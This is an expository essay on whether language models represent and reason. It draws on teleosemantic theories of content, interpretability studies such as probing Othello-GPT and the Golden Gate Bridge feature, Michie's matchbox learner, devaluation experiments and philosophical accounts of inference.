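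Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, describes it as a difficulty for what Jerry Fodor named the crude causal theory, on which a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. But things that aren't cats, such as a small dog at dusk, sometimes cause the symbol for cats. A stricter notion of information doesn't help. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that Dretske's notion is factive. A state can carry the information that a fly is present only if a fly is present, so no state could carry false information.

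This is why Dretske needs the third step. Catching flies fed the frog's ancestors and catching pellets would not have, so the cells' function is to detect flies, and they respond to pellets by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* covers theories that explain what a state is about partly by its function.

Functions can be ambiguous in much the same way. The frog's ancestors survived because the cells detected flies, but also because they detected food and small dark moving things, which were mostly the same objects around a pond. Responding to the pellet is a mistake under the first two descriptions but not the third. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this indeterminacy the main objection to such theories.

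Dretske discussed a similar case. In the northern hemisphere, some bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards the oxygen-poor water they need. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. One could say that the magnets misrepresented the direction of safe water, or that they correctly indicated magnetic north and the bacterium was unlucky. Dretske thought that in so simple a creature there may be no fact of the matter, and that clear cases of error require an organism that can learn. Philosophers still disagree about how much theories like his achieved. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, reports a conversation with three philosophers who held that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, though its author thought the theories had made important progress.

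Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to join correlation with function fails, but that its failure points towards a better theory. One difficulty is that a useful detector needn't be a reliable sign. A mouse might run from every hawk's shadow and from a fifth of all other shadows. If only 1% of shadows belong to hawks, then only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5%, of its alarms are correct. Evolution could still favour the alarm, because a needless run does the mouse little harm and hawks are deadly. Though unreliable, the alarm is correlated with hawks, since a shadow that triggers it is about five times as likely as the average shadow to be a hawk's. A theory of representation should therefore require only a useful correlation at the first step.

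*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) describes a harder case, in which a state is wrong in the same way every time. Objects may have no colours, in which case our experience of a ripe tomato always misrepresents it. Dretske's theory has trouble allowing for this, because the experience still tracks some property of the tomato's surface, and the theory would count that property as what the experience represents.

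### Swampman

The best-known objection to grounding function in history comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped any of its states, so on a theory like Dretske's, none of them has a function or is about anything. Many people find that absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists the theories of Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Dretske and Karen Neander among the targets of this intuition.

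Davidson accepted the conclusion. He said that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone. Dretske defended a similar view by imagining that lightning produces a duplicate of his car. The duplicate contains something that looks like a fuel gauge, but its needle doesn't move. Dretske argued that we can't call this gauge broken, because nothing ever gave it the function of showing the fuel level. Swampman might not lack functions for long, though, because it would start to learn as soon as it began to act.

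Millikan, Neander and Papineau have replied that their theories explain what representation is in real organisms, so an imaginary organism can't refute them. This reply is weaker than it seems, because real cases can raise the same problem. For example, a useful detector that first appears by mutation works before selection has had any chance to favour it.

The Swampman case does show that a state can guide behavior now without the usual history, because the copy would find its way home as easily as Davidson. On the historical view, the past sets the standard by which a state is right or wrong, and the present wiring determines what the state does. Researchers can study both in a language model, because they can examine its wiring directly and often have records of its training. Copying the model's file doesn't create a Swampman, because the copy's weights come from the original's training.

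### Testing for representation in a language model

Researchers can read and change any value inside a running neural network, which is hard to do in the brains of Millikan's frogs and Dretske's jays. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to explain how experiments can test the conditions for representation. A model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. A probe tests whether the model's internal state carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and an intervention tests whether the model uses that information. When researchers erased it, models got worse at choosing verbs.

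A successful probe is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a network's state and a grammatical property. The network computes its state from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality, the state can't contain more information about the grammar than the sentence does. An ideal probe would therefore do at least as well with the raw text. In the paper's estimates for one grammatical task, BERT, an earlier language model, had at most 12% more information than word vectors that ignore context. So a simple probe's success mainly shows that the network has put the information in a form that is easy to read.

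Neuroscientists face the same problem. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, complain that many theories assume that brain states are about the world, which is hard to distinguish from putting a little person in the skull to do the thinking. Researchers who use a probe can easily make the same mistake, because they are the ones reading the state. They can avoid it by intervening on the state and checking what the rest of the network does with it.

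The remaining condition is that the state can be wrong. Suppose the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Millière and Buckner propose checking whether the probe reads the state as singular, then shifting the state towards plural and seeing whether the verb changes. The possible results support different explanations:

| Probe reads | Verb after a shift towards plural | Likely explanation |
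|---|---|---|
| Singular | "are" | The model misrepresented the subject as singular |
| Singular | still "is" | The error came from somewhere else |
| Plural | (no shift needed) | The model had the number right but didn't use it |

The first result would still be inconclusive evidence of misrepresentation, because the shift might change more than the number. Calling it misrepresentation also assumes that the state is supposed to track the subject's number. Training can explain why it is. Choosing the wrong verb raises the penalty, so the training algorithm strengthens states that help the model choose the right one, much as a bad meal changes the jay.

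Some philosophers would drop the condition about error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from a 2023 paper by Harding: a state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent. Harding includes the third because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The 2025 paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a checklist for finding representations doesn't need the third criterion. A correct state can indeed lead to a wrong answer if the rest of the network misuses it, as in the last row of the table. But if a state could never be wrong, it's hard to say how a representation would differ from any other cause inside the network.

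### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched for representations in Claude 3 Sonnet without choosing in advance what to look for. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few "features", which are directions in the vector space. One of the millions of features they found was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge.

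Pohl and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things that scientists may show about a response in the brain. All four also apply to this feature, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss in detail in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

- It is *sensitive* to the bridge. It responds even to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF".
- It is *specific*. It responds only weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, so it isn't just a feature for bridges or famous sights.
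- It is *invariant* to other differences. It responds in several languages, and to pictures as well as text.
- It is *functional*, meaning that later processing uses it.

The evidence for the last of these comes from an experiment in which researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none, but this time it claimed to be the bridge and described its orange color and cables. With the feature amplified, Claude also steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

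Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that the feature merely correlates with the bridge. Any network that predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with what the text describes, so finding one doesn't show that it is about the bridge. They answer that amplifying the feature changed what Claude wrote, so the feature does more than correlate. That's right, but a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation and may produce effects that the feature never normally has. A better test of ordinary use is to switch the feature off and see whether the model gets worse at questions about the bridge but not at questions about other landmarks.

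Another feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and the researchers associated it with transit infrastructure, but it also responded to wormholes. It may represent transit infrastructure and be wrong about wormholes, or it may represent anything that carries travellers from one place to another and be right about them. More examples of what activates it won't settle this, for the same reason that more examples don't settle what the frog's cells detect. Researchers would need to know which of the feature's responses helped the model in training.

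### Do neural networks contain only correlations?

Some researchers think that searching inside neural networks to learn how they work rests on a confusion. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that we already know how the networks work, because people designed their structure, chose their purpose and specified the mathematical function they should approximate. They consider it inappropriate at best to call a network a black box. They also write that neural networks, as statistical models, "can only but provide correlations".

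The blogger kripken agrees that we know what a network is for and how each unit works, but points out that this leaves out the procedure in between. Two chess programs can have the same goal and run on the same computer, yet one may look three moves ahead while the other relies on memorised positions. Knowing which is which would help you beat them. Kripken also replies to the claim about correlations by arguing that a large enough network running in a loop can, in principle, carry out any procedure a computer can. So if a laptop that checks a proof does more than provide correlations, a network could too.

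This reply shows only what some network could do. Kripken acknowledges that nobody knows whether training finds such procedures in general, and a network can also approximate a lookup table. We therefore have to examine a particular model to find out what it does.

"Only correlations" can mean that a network learned from correlations or that the trained network contains nothing else. The first is true of pretraining, where the network adjusts to which tokens appear together, but the second doesn't follow from it. Kripken cites an example from the writer Ted Chiang. If you wanted to compress a file of a million sums as much as possible, the best way would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. The program would come from the examples, but it would also handle sums that weren't in the file.

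Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?* describes research suggesting that some language models do something similar. They turn whole numbers into positions on a circle or helix and add them by rotating. Similarly, turning a dial numbered 0 to 9 forward 5 places from 7 gives 2, the last digit of 12. Rotation is a procedure for adding, regardless of the data the model learned it from.

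Even a tiny network can compute something that simple correlations don't reveal. Suppose two switches are each on half the time, independently, and a network should output 1 when exactly one of them is on. The correct output is uncorrelated with either switch, because it is 1 half the time whether that switch is on or off. Guest and colleagues ask what difference it makes to have thousands of units if we understand one. Part of the answer is that three units can compute this function and one can't.

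They could reply that the output still correlates with the two switches taken together, which is true. But in that sense a calculator's answers also correlate with the keys someone presses, so the word "correlation" no longer distinguishes neural networks from anything else that computes. Gyges similarly considers it correct but misleading to call a network "just statistics". He says that knowing rivers are just water tells him almost nothing about any given river.

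Guest and Martin (2023) make a better argument against reading too much into a model's success. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, they criticise researchers who infer what a network represents from how well it matches people's behaviour or brain activity. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats their example of two clocks that look identical from outside, although one is digital and the other analog. But this is a reason to examine what happens inside a network, which researchers can do with probes and interventions.

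### Can training make a state about the world?

Grammatical number is a property of text, so training on text can give a state the function of tracking it. The Golden Gate Bridge is outside language, and Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 whether next-token prediction could give a network's states the function of representing such things. One reason for doubt is that text and the world can disagree. Many writers have repeated the myth that Napoleon was unusually short. When a network predicts one of their sentences, pretraining penalises it for giving a high probability to "average" where the writer put "short". So pretraining seems to favour states that track what people write, which usually but not always matches the world.

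Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. People who compare the model's answers favor accuracy, among other qualities, and training then strengthens the states that help the model give accurate answers. Those states acquire their function as the jay's state acquired the function of tracking monarchs. If this is right, a model could represent the world without cameras or a body, and adding them wouldn't be enough unless training also selected for accuracy.

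People can reward only what they *believe* is accurate. Whenever the raters are right, a state that tracks the truth earns the same reward as one that tracks what they will accept. Similarly, detecting flies and detecting small dark things were equally useful to frogs when the small dark things around them were flies. Training on answers that a machine can check reduces this problem, because a program that crashes fails its test whatever anyone thinks of it, but most facts about bridges and emperors can't be checked this way.

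Later training could also give an existing state a new function by selecting it for a new effect. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may exist after pretraining because it helped predict text, and then gain a new function, as feathers probably did when animals that had them for warmth began to fly. To show this, researchers would have to compare the model before and after later training and find that the feature survived or grew stronger because it made answers about the bridge more accurate.

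## Learning which states lead to which outcomes

A jay that avoids monarch butterflies because one made it sick has learned that eating them tends to lead to sickness. Someone who says that thinking is "correlating states with outcomes" may mean this kind of learning, rather than the way a thermometer's reading matches the temperature of a room. This idea is more promising because a system that learns this way improves with experience and can prepare for things that haven't happened yet, although a stack of matchboxes can also learn this way.

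### A machine made of matchboxes

In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the machine. MENACE always moves first. It has a box for each of the 287 positions it can face, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each colour of bead stands for a square. The box for the empty board starts with four beads for a corner, four for the middle of a side and four for the centre.

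To choose a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The colour of the first bead to reach the front determines the move. When the game ends, the operator updates each box used in it, adding three extra beads of the colour that came out after a win, or one extra bead after a draw. After a loss, the operator removes the bead that came out.

Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, so each game changes them more. Michie wanted this because the most recent choices probably bear more of the responsibility for the result. In a new box with three colours, each colour has a 33% chance of coming out, and one game changes that chance as follows:

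| MENACE's move | Beads of each colour | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 47% | 38% | 27% |
| Second | 3 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Third | 2 | 56% | 43% | 20% |
| Fourth | 1 | 67% | 50% | 0% |

Michie then simulated a similar learner on a computer, at about a game a second. When both sides learned, they reached a near-expert level after a few hundred games. A learner that faced a random opponent also improved but never became infallible. Michie thought the rewards were too strong, so the learner kept making some bad moves that had succeeded early on by luck.

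### Does the matchbox machine think?

Michie regarded trial-and-error learning as a mental activity, and he thought the problem of artificial intelligence was to reduce such activities to elementary arithmetic and logic. He would have rejected the argument that a machine made of beads can't think because beads can't think. Individual neurons don't think either, so the simplicity of the parts doesn't settle whether the whole system can.

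The beads arguably even represent something. A box full of gold beads carries information about which move has gone well in that position, and it controls the machine's play because it carries that information. It can also be wrong, for example after a run of lucky wins. On a theory like Dretske's, learning has given the beads the function of indicating good moves.

However, nothing in MENACE leads from one of these states to another. If it loses because it failed to block a line, the loss changes only the boxes used in that game, and it has to learn to block again in every other position. Michie did the only generalising when he decided to count mirror images as one position. MENACE is a lookup table like Block's machine, except that playing fills it in, so nobody has to think of the moves beforehand. It learns, and it may have states that are about good moves, but it doesn't think, because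 thinking requires going from one content to another.

### Learning from surprise

In MENACE a draw always earns one bead, even if the machine has been winning every game. Michie later changed the computer program to compare each result with the average of past results. A draw then counted as a reward for a player that usually lost and as a punishment for one that usually won. A learning rule now common in psychology and computer science works in much the same way:

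new value = old value + rate × surprise

The surprise is the result minus the old value, so a result equal to the old value leaves it unchanged. Suppose a position has a value of 0.5, a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the rate is 0.1. After a win, the surprise is 0.5, so the value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the next game from that position ends in a loss, the surprise is −0.55, and the value falls to 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.495.

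A learner can also apply the rule before the game ends, by treating the value of the next position as the result. If a position worth 0.5 leads to one worth 0.9, its value rises to 0.54. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the wins to the moves that led to them. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to play strong backgammon this way. It used a neural network to estimate the values, so updating the value of one position also changed the values of similar positions. MENACE can't do this because it has a separate box for each position.

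### Stored values and models that run forward

A stored value summarises how well things have gone from a position but doesn't show why. A system can instead use a model of what each action leads to. It works out where each action would take it and what could happen next, then chooses the action with the best result. Researchers call learning from stored values model-free and planning with a model model-based.

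Suppose two commuters take the same road to work, one because it has usually been quick and the other because they chose it from a map. If the city closes a bridge on that road, the commuter with the map can work out a new route that morning, while the other may have to be late a few times before changing routes. But consulting a map takes longer than following a habit, and many systems combine the two. Chess programs, for example, look several moves ahead and then use a stored method to estimate how good the resulting positions are.

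Similarly, suppose the players of noughts and crosses agree that three in a row now loses. A person who understands the game will play differently on the next move. MENACE will keep completing lines until enough losses have removed the beads for those moves from its boxes, because no part of it records that a move completes a line.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists use a similar change to find out how an animal is choosing. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind for free. They then took the lever away and made some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When they returned the lever, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they'd worked for pressed it less than the others did.

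The test depends on the lever delivering no food in this final stage. If pressing had produced a nasty pellet, a rat could have lowered its stored value for pressing, but nothing bad had ever followed a press. Suppose pressing had produced a pellet 90% of the time, and a pellet was worth 1. The stored value of pressing would be 0.9, and a model would also give 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the pellet's value then drops to −1, the model gives 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, but the stored value stays at 0.9 until the rat presses the lever and learns otherwise.

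A failure on this test doesn't prove that the animal has no model. Adams reported in 1982 that rats kept pressing a lever for a devalued food if they had earned 500 pellets in training, but not if they had earned only 100. The extra training probably turned pressing into a habit that no longer depended on knowing what the lever did, rather than destroying that knowledge.

A learner can also pass the devaluation test without running a model forward. Peter Dayan described one in 1993 that stores, for each state, how often it expects to reach every other state later. If a food goes bad, it multiplies these expectations by the new values. Changing the route instead of the food can reveal that it isn't using a model. Suppose room A leads to room B, which leads to food, and the learner is then started in B several times and finds that B now leads nowhere. A system with a model can infer that A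 no longer leads to food either. Dayan's learner still expects food from A until it has walked from A to B again.

### Predicting and acting

Accurate predictions of which outcomes follow which states can still lead to harmful decisions. In the 1990s a research project trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, later described how one system had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals were sending these patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that followed the prediction would have sent them home.

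Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients with asthma die under intensive care, that 20% would die at home, and that 10% of other patients die. The records then correctly give P(death | asthma) = 5%, half the rate for everyone else. But the hospital needs to know

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 20%

In this notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" means that someone intervenes to set the treatment, regardless of what would normally determine it. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they contain hardly any patients with asthma who went home.

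MENACE avoids this mistake because it picks its own moves at random, by shaking a matchbox, so no hidden factor causes both the move and the result. In this one respect it has better evidence than a language model in pretraining, which is adjusted to fit records of what people did and wrote. Reinforcement learning later lets the model act and receive the results. The pretraining records also include reports of experiments and explanations of why patients with asthma did so well, and people learn most of what they know about causes by reading and listening too. So pretraining on text doesn't rule out knowledge of causes, though accurate prediction isn't enough to establish it.

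### A network that learned Othello

Researchers have looked for models of this kind inside small networks whose "world" they fully understand. In an early study, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million move lists from the board game Othello. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, but the network received only the names of squares, such as "E3", without the rules or any indication that there was a board.

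The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's internal state with up to 98% accuracy. The researchers then changed that state so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions contained 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was even lower, at 0.06. The network can't have stored the right moves for those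 boards, because it had never seen a game that led to them.

These probes were themselves small neural networks, so they may have worked out part of the board on their own. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt. Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums, had failed to find black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black discs are "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones, so finding a disc's colour means combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't combine these two facts, just as it couldn't combine the two switches in the previous section. Simple probes trained to find "mine" and "yours" instead were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single direction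 to the network's state was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 mistakes on average.

The finding extends to other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that they could match moves to the right squares with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples linking the two.

### One model or many local rules?

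Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it, but that doesn't show how it works out the board. A programmer would write one short rule for trapping discs and apply it in every direction. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that the network instead uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 now belongs to that player, which is often but not always true. The 2024 analysis couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure.

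Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has the right list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board is fully correct. This becomes more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models generally mix sophisticated and shallow mechanisms, and that we should ask which of them is handling a given task.

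Vafa and colleagues tested how Othello networks use the board when the task changes. They trained the networks further on small sets of examples in which every board had a randomly chosen label, 0 or 1, then checked how they labelled other games. A network that sorts games by their boards should treat two games alike if they reach the same board and differently if they don't. The networks often failed to do this, and they were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. In another test, a network that had to draw the board often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

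That is what one would expect from training that rewarded only legal moves. But when the new task was to say whether black or white had more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, while one that started from scratch was right 75% of the time. You can't work out who has more discs from the legal moves alone, so the first network must have kept other information about the board.

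### Predicting orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems it wasn't trained on. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he knew that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The same law explains tides and falling apples.

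To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on thousands of solar systems and had a program look for the formula that best matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, one of which was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

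The researchers also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the path of a planet and ten of the true force values, without being told what the values represented, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, though these models can easily recite Newton's law. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have come out since.

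The result shows that a transformer can predict extremely well without Newton's law, but leaves open whether it could learn the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that details of the set-up got in the way. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network began with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate forces. They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small errors to past positions during training so that the networks learned to correct them.

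What these networks learned depended on how much of the past they received. When a network had the last 100 positions, a simple probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit for the force was only about 0.9. When a network had just two positions, the pattern reversed, and the fit for the force was 0.999. Physics explains why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

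If an object moves from 10 to 12 and nothing pulls on it, it will be at 14 next. If the sun pulls it back, it might reach only 13.5. A network given only two positions can predict that half-unit difference only by accounting for the pull, whereas a network given a hundred can extend the curve they form.

The network that had learned ellipses predicted more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the network with less information about the force. The difference should matter when someone acts on the system. If a rocket pushes the planet, an ellipse fitted to its old positions no longer predicts its path, but the force can still be calculated from the planet's current position. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the underlying law would handle such unfamiliar cases.

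Even the "Newtonian" network may have learned less than Newton's law. Every sun in the simulation had the same mass, so the network never had to learn what a heavier sun would do. The evidence also comes only from probes, with no intervention to check whether the network uses the force to make its predictions.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A model can represent a board or an orbit without looking ahead to choose what to do. The clearest evidence of looking ahead inside a language model is Anthropic's 2025 study from the first section, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared a rhyme before writing the line. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line, which ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they put in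 "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", though the word doesn't rhyme.

This is a little like the devaluation test, because when the experimenters changed the goal, the steps towards it changed at once, without new training. A fixed habit of following "grab it" with one line wouldn't adapt like that. So the model had a target and chose earlier words to suit it, which is a simple kind of planning.

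It is still much less than running a model of the world forward. The researchers changed the target directly, whereas the rats had to connect two separate experiences to work out that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The features also don't show that the model compared a possible line ending in "rabbit" with one ending in "habit". It may have picked the more strongly associated word and written towards it. To find signs of comparison, researchers could look for states that track how good each possible line would be, and check whether changing those states changes which word the model picks.

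## What makes a process reasoning

Reasoning requires drawing a conclusion from premises. A model that picks "rabbit" and then writes a line leading up to it has a goal, but it hasn't drawn such a conclusion. A simple syllogism is enough to compare accounts of what drawing a conclusion involves.

1. All birds have feathers.
2. Penguins are birds.
3. So penguins have feathers.

A person reasons when they work out a conclusion from premises, but not when they only remember it from a documentary. Philosophers disagree about what explains this difference, and the accounts below are ordered from the most demanding to the least.

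### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain wets the streets, and concludes that the streets are wet. This takes almost no effort, but Boghossian thinks the person has still done something. On his view, anyone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the Taking Condition.

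The condition is meant to separate inference from association. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) imagines a gloomy man who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with "But there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought depends on what the first is about, but the man doesn't infer it from the first.

On this account, machines don't reason. Boghossian is interested in inference for which we can hold the thinker responsible, and he says that when a machine goes wrong, we blame at most its designers, builders or users. He excludes animals too, because he finds it hard to see how they could have done otherwise. But he says it's up to us which features we care about, and he allows that a looser notion may describe what animals and machines do. His denial is therefore mostly about responsibility and leaves open how a machine gets from one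 state to another.

*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Carroll, 1895) raises a problem for the Taking Condition. A tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to accept the conclusion that follows from them. In the penguin example, it would first want Achilles to write down the further premise that if all birds have feathers and penguins are birds, then penguins have feathers. It accepts that too, then asks for another premise saying that if the first three are true, the conclusion is true. Achilles writes down more than a thousand of these premises and never reaches the conclusion. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is another belief, the reasoner still needs a way to get from the enlarged set of beliefs to the conclusion, and the same demand arises again.

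Boghossian answers that taking differs from ordinary belief. We get it from a vivid impression that the conclusion must follow, so we don't need an inference to arrive at it. He compares its effect to that of a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, which guides the stroke without the player working anything out. Declan Smithies doubts this in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. The player may be drawing a quick inference, and if so, the example can't show how taking could guide us without one.

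*Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way 2016) adds that young children and animals seem to reason without having any concept of support. Boghossian replies that the taking can be tacit, like knowing how to unlock your phone without thinking about it, and that children understand "so" early on. He also points out that it would be odd to infer something while denying that your premises support it. McHugh and Way discuss someone who concludes from a horoscope that they'll pass a test, while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. They think this is odd because it's plainly irrational, and explaining it that way doesn't require a second belief in every inference. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that the topic is what a person does, rather than what some part of the brain does, but would drop the taking condition.

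That seems right for a general definition. A mathematician checking a proof takes each line to support the next, but the condition has to be interpreted very loosely to cover a child playing hide and seek.

### Rules that nobody has to think about

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, stop the regress by treating the rule as part of how the mind works. If a mind is made so that thoughts of the form "all F are G" and "x is F" lead it to "x is G", it doesn't also need to think that they should. They call such a step a bare inferential transition and set three requirements for it.

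- The states have parts arranged as in a sentence, so "penguins are birds" contains a part for penguins and a part for birds.
- A logical rule built into the system leads from one state to the other because of how those parts are arranged.
- Nothing else is responsible for the step.

The thinker needn't be aware of any of this. In a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, people saw a statement such as "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then "p" appeared for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that they didn't consciously see it. They still responded to "q" more quickly. When the hidden statement was "q", they were no quicker to respond to "p", which doesn't follow from "q" and "if p then q". We would expect association to work in both directions, so the asymmetry suggests that an unconscious process followed the logic.

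The two kinds of step also change in different ways. If you learned that bananas are really red, you would stop inferring that a banana will be yellow. But if an experiment had trained you to think of the sun exploding whenever you think of a certain president, learning that the two are unrelated wouldn't break the habit, and you would have to encounter one without the other repeatedly.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is also disposed to endorse the step by thinking "therefore". A logician who rejects a basic rule might still follow it automatically without endorsing it. The richer kind preserves much of what Boghossian wanted, but they don't require it for all inference.

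### Steps that work for any content

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation. Millière and Buckner illustrate the first with a network that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", a step that works only for those words. A non-content-specific step uses the same procedure whatever the inputs are about, as when someone applies the penguin argument to cats and fur. The procedure needn't be a rule of inference. A method for sorting any list into alphabetical order also qualifies, so Shea's non-content-specific category covers more than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition does. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea argues that human conceptual reasoning uses both styles, which have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

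Cameron Buckner's account, designed for animals, requires even less. An animal can reason by judging that its situation resembles others, using something like a mental map, without sentences or logic. Boghossian discusses a possible example, the piping plover. A nesting plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing this for a particular visitor once it learns from experience that the visitor is harmless. A frog, in contrast, will snap at one pellet after another. Researchers usually demand more before they credit an animal with thought. Buckner's *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’* describes a long-standing practice of accepting a cognitive explanation only after ruling out associative ones.

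Here is how the penguin argument fares on each account, supposing that the person or model gets the answer from the premises.

| What reasoning requires | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | Reasons, even if the taking is tacit | Doesn't reason, since nobody holds it responsible |
| A built-in logical rule over sentence-like states | Reasons, consciously or not | Reasons if its states have the right structure and such a rule controls the step |
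| A procedure that works for any content | Reasons if the same steps would work for cats and fur | The same |
| A general procedure, which may use similarity | Reasons | Reasons if it isn't just repeating a stored answer |

A correct answer reached by association, such as saying "feathers" because the word often follows "penguins", fails on all four. But suppose someone ignores the premises and concludes that penguins have feathers because ducks do and penguins are a lot like ducks. On Buckner's account, this is reasoning, even though the person didn't use the syllogism or any other logical rule.

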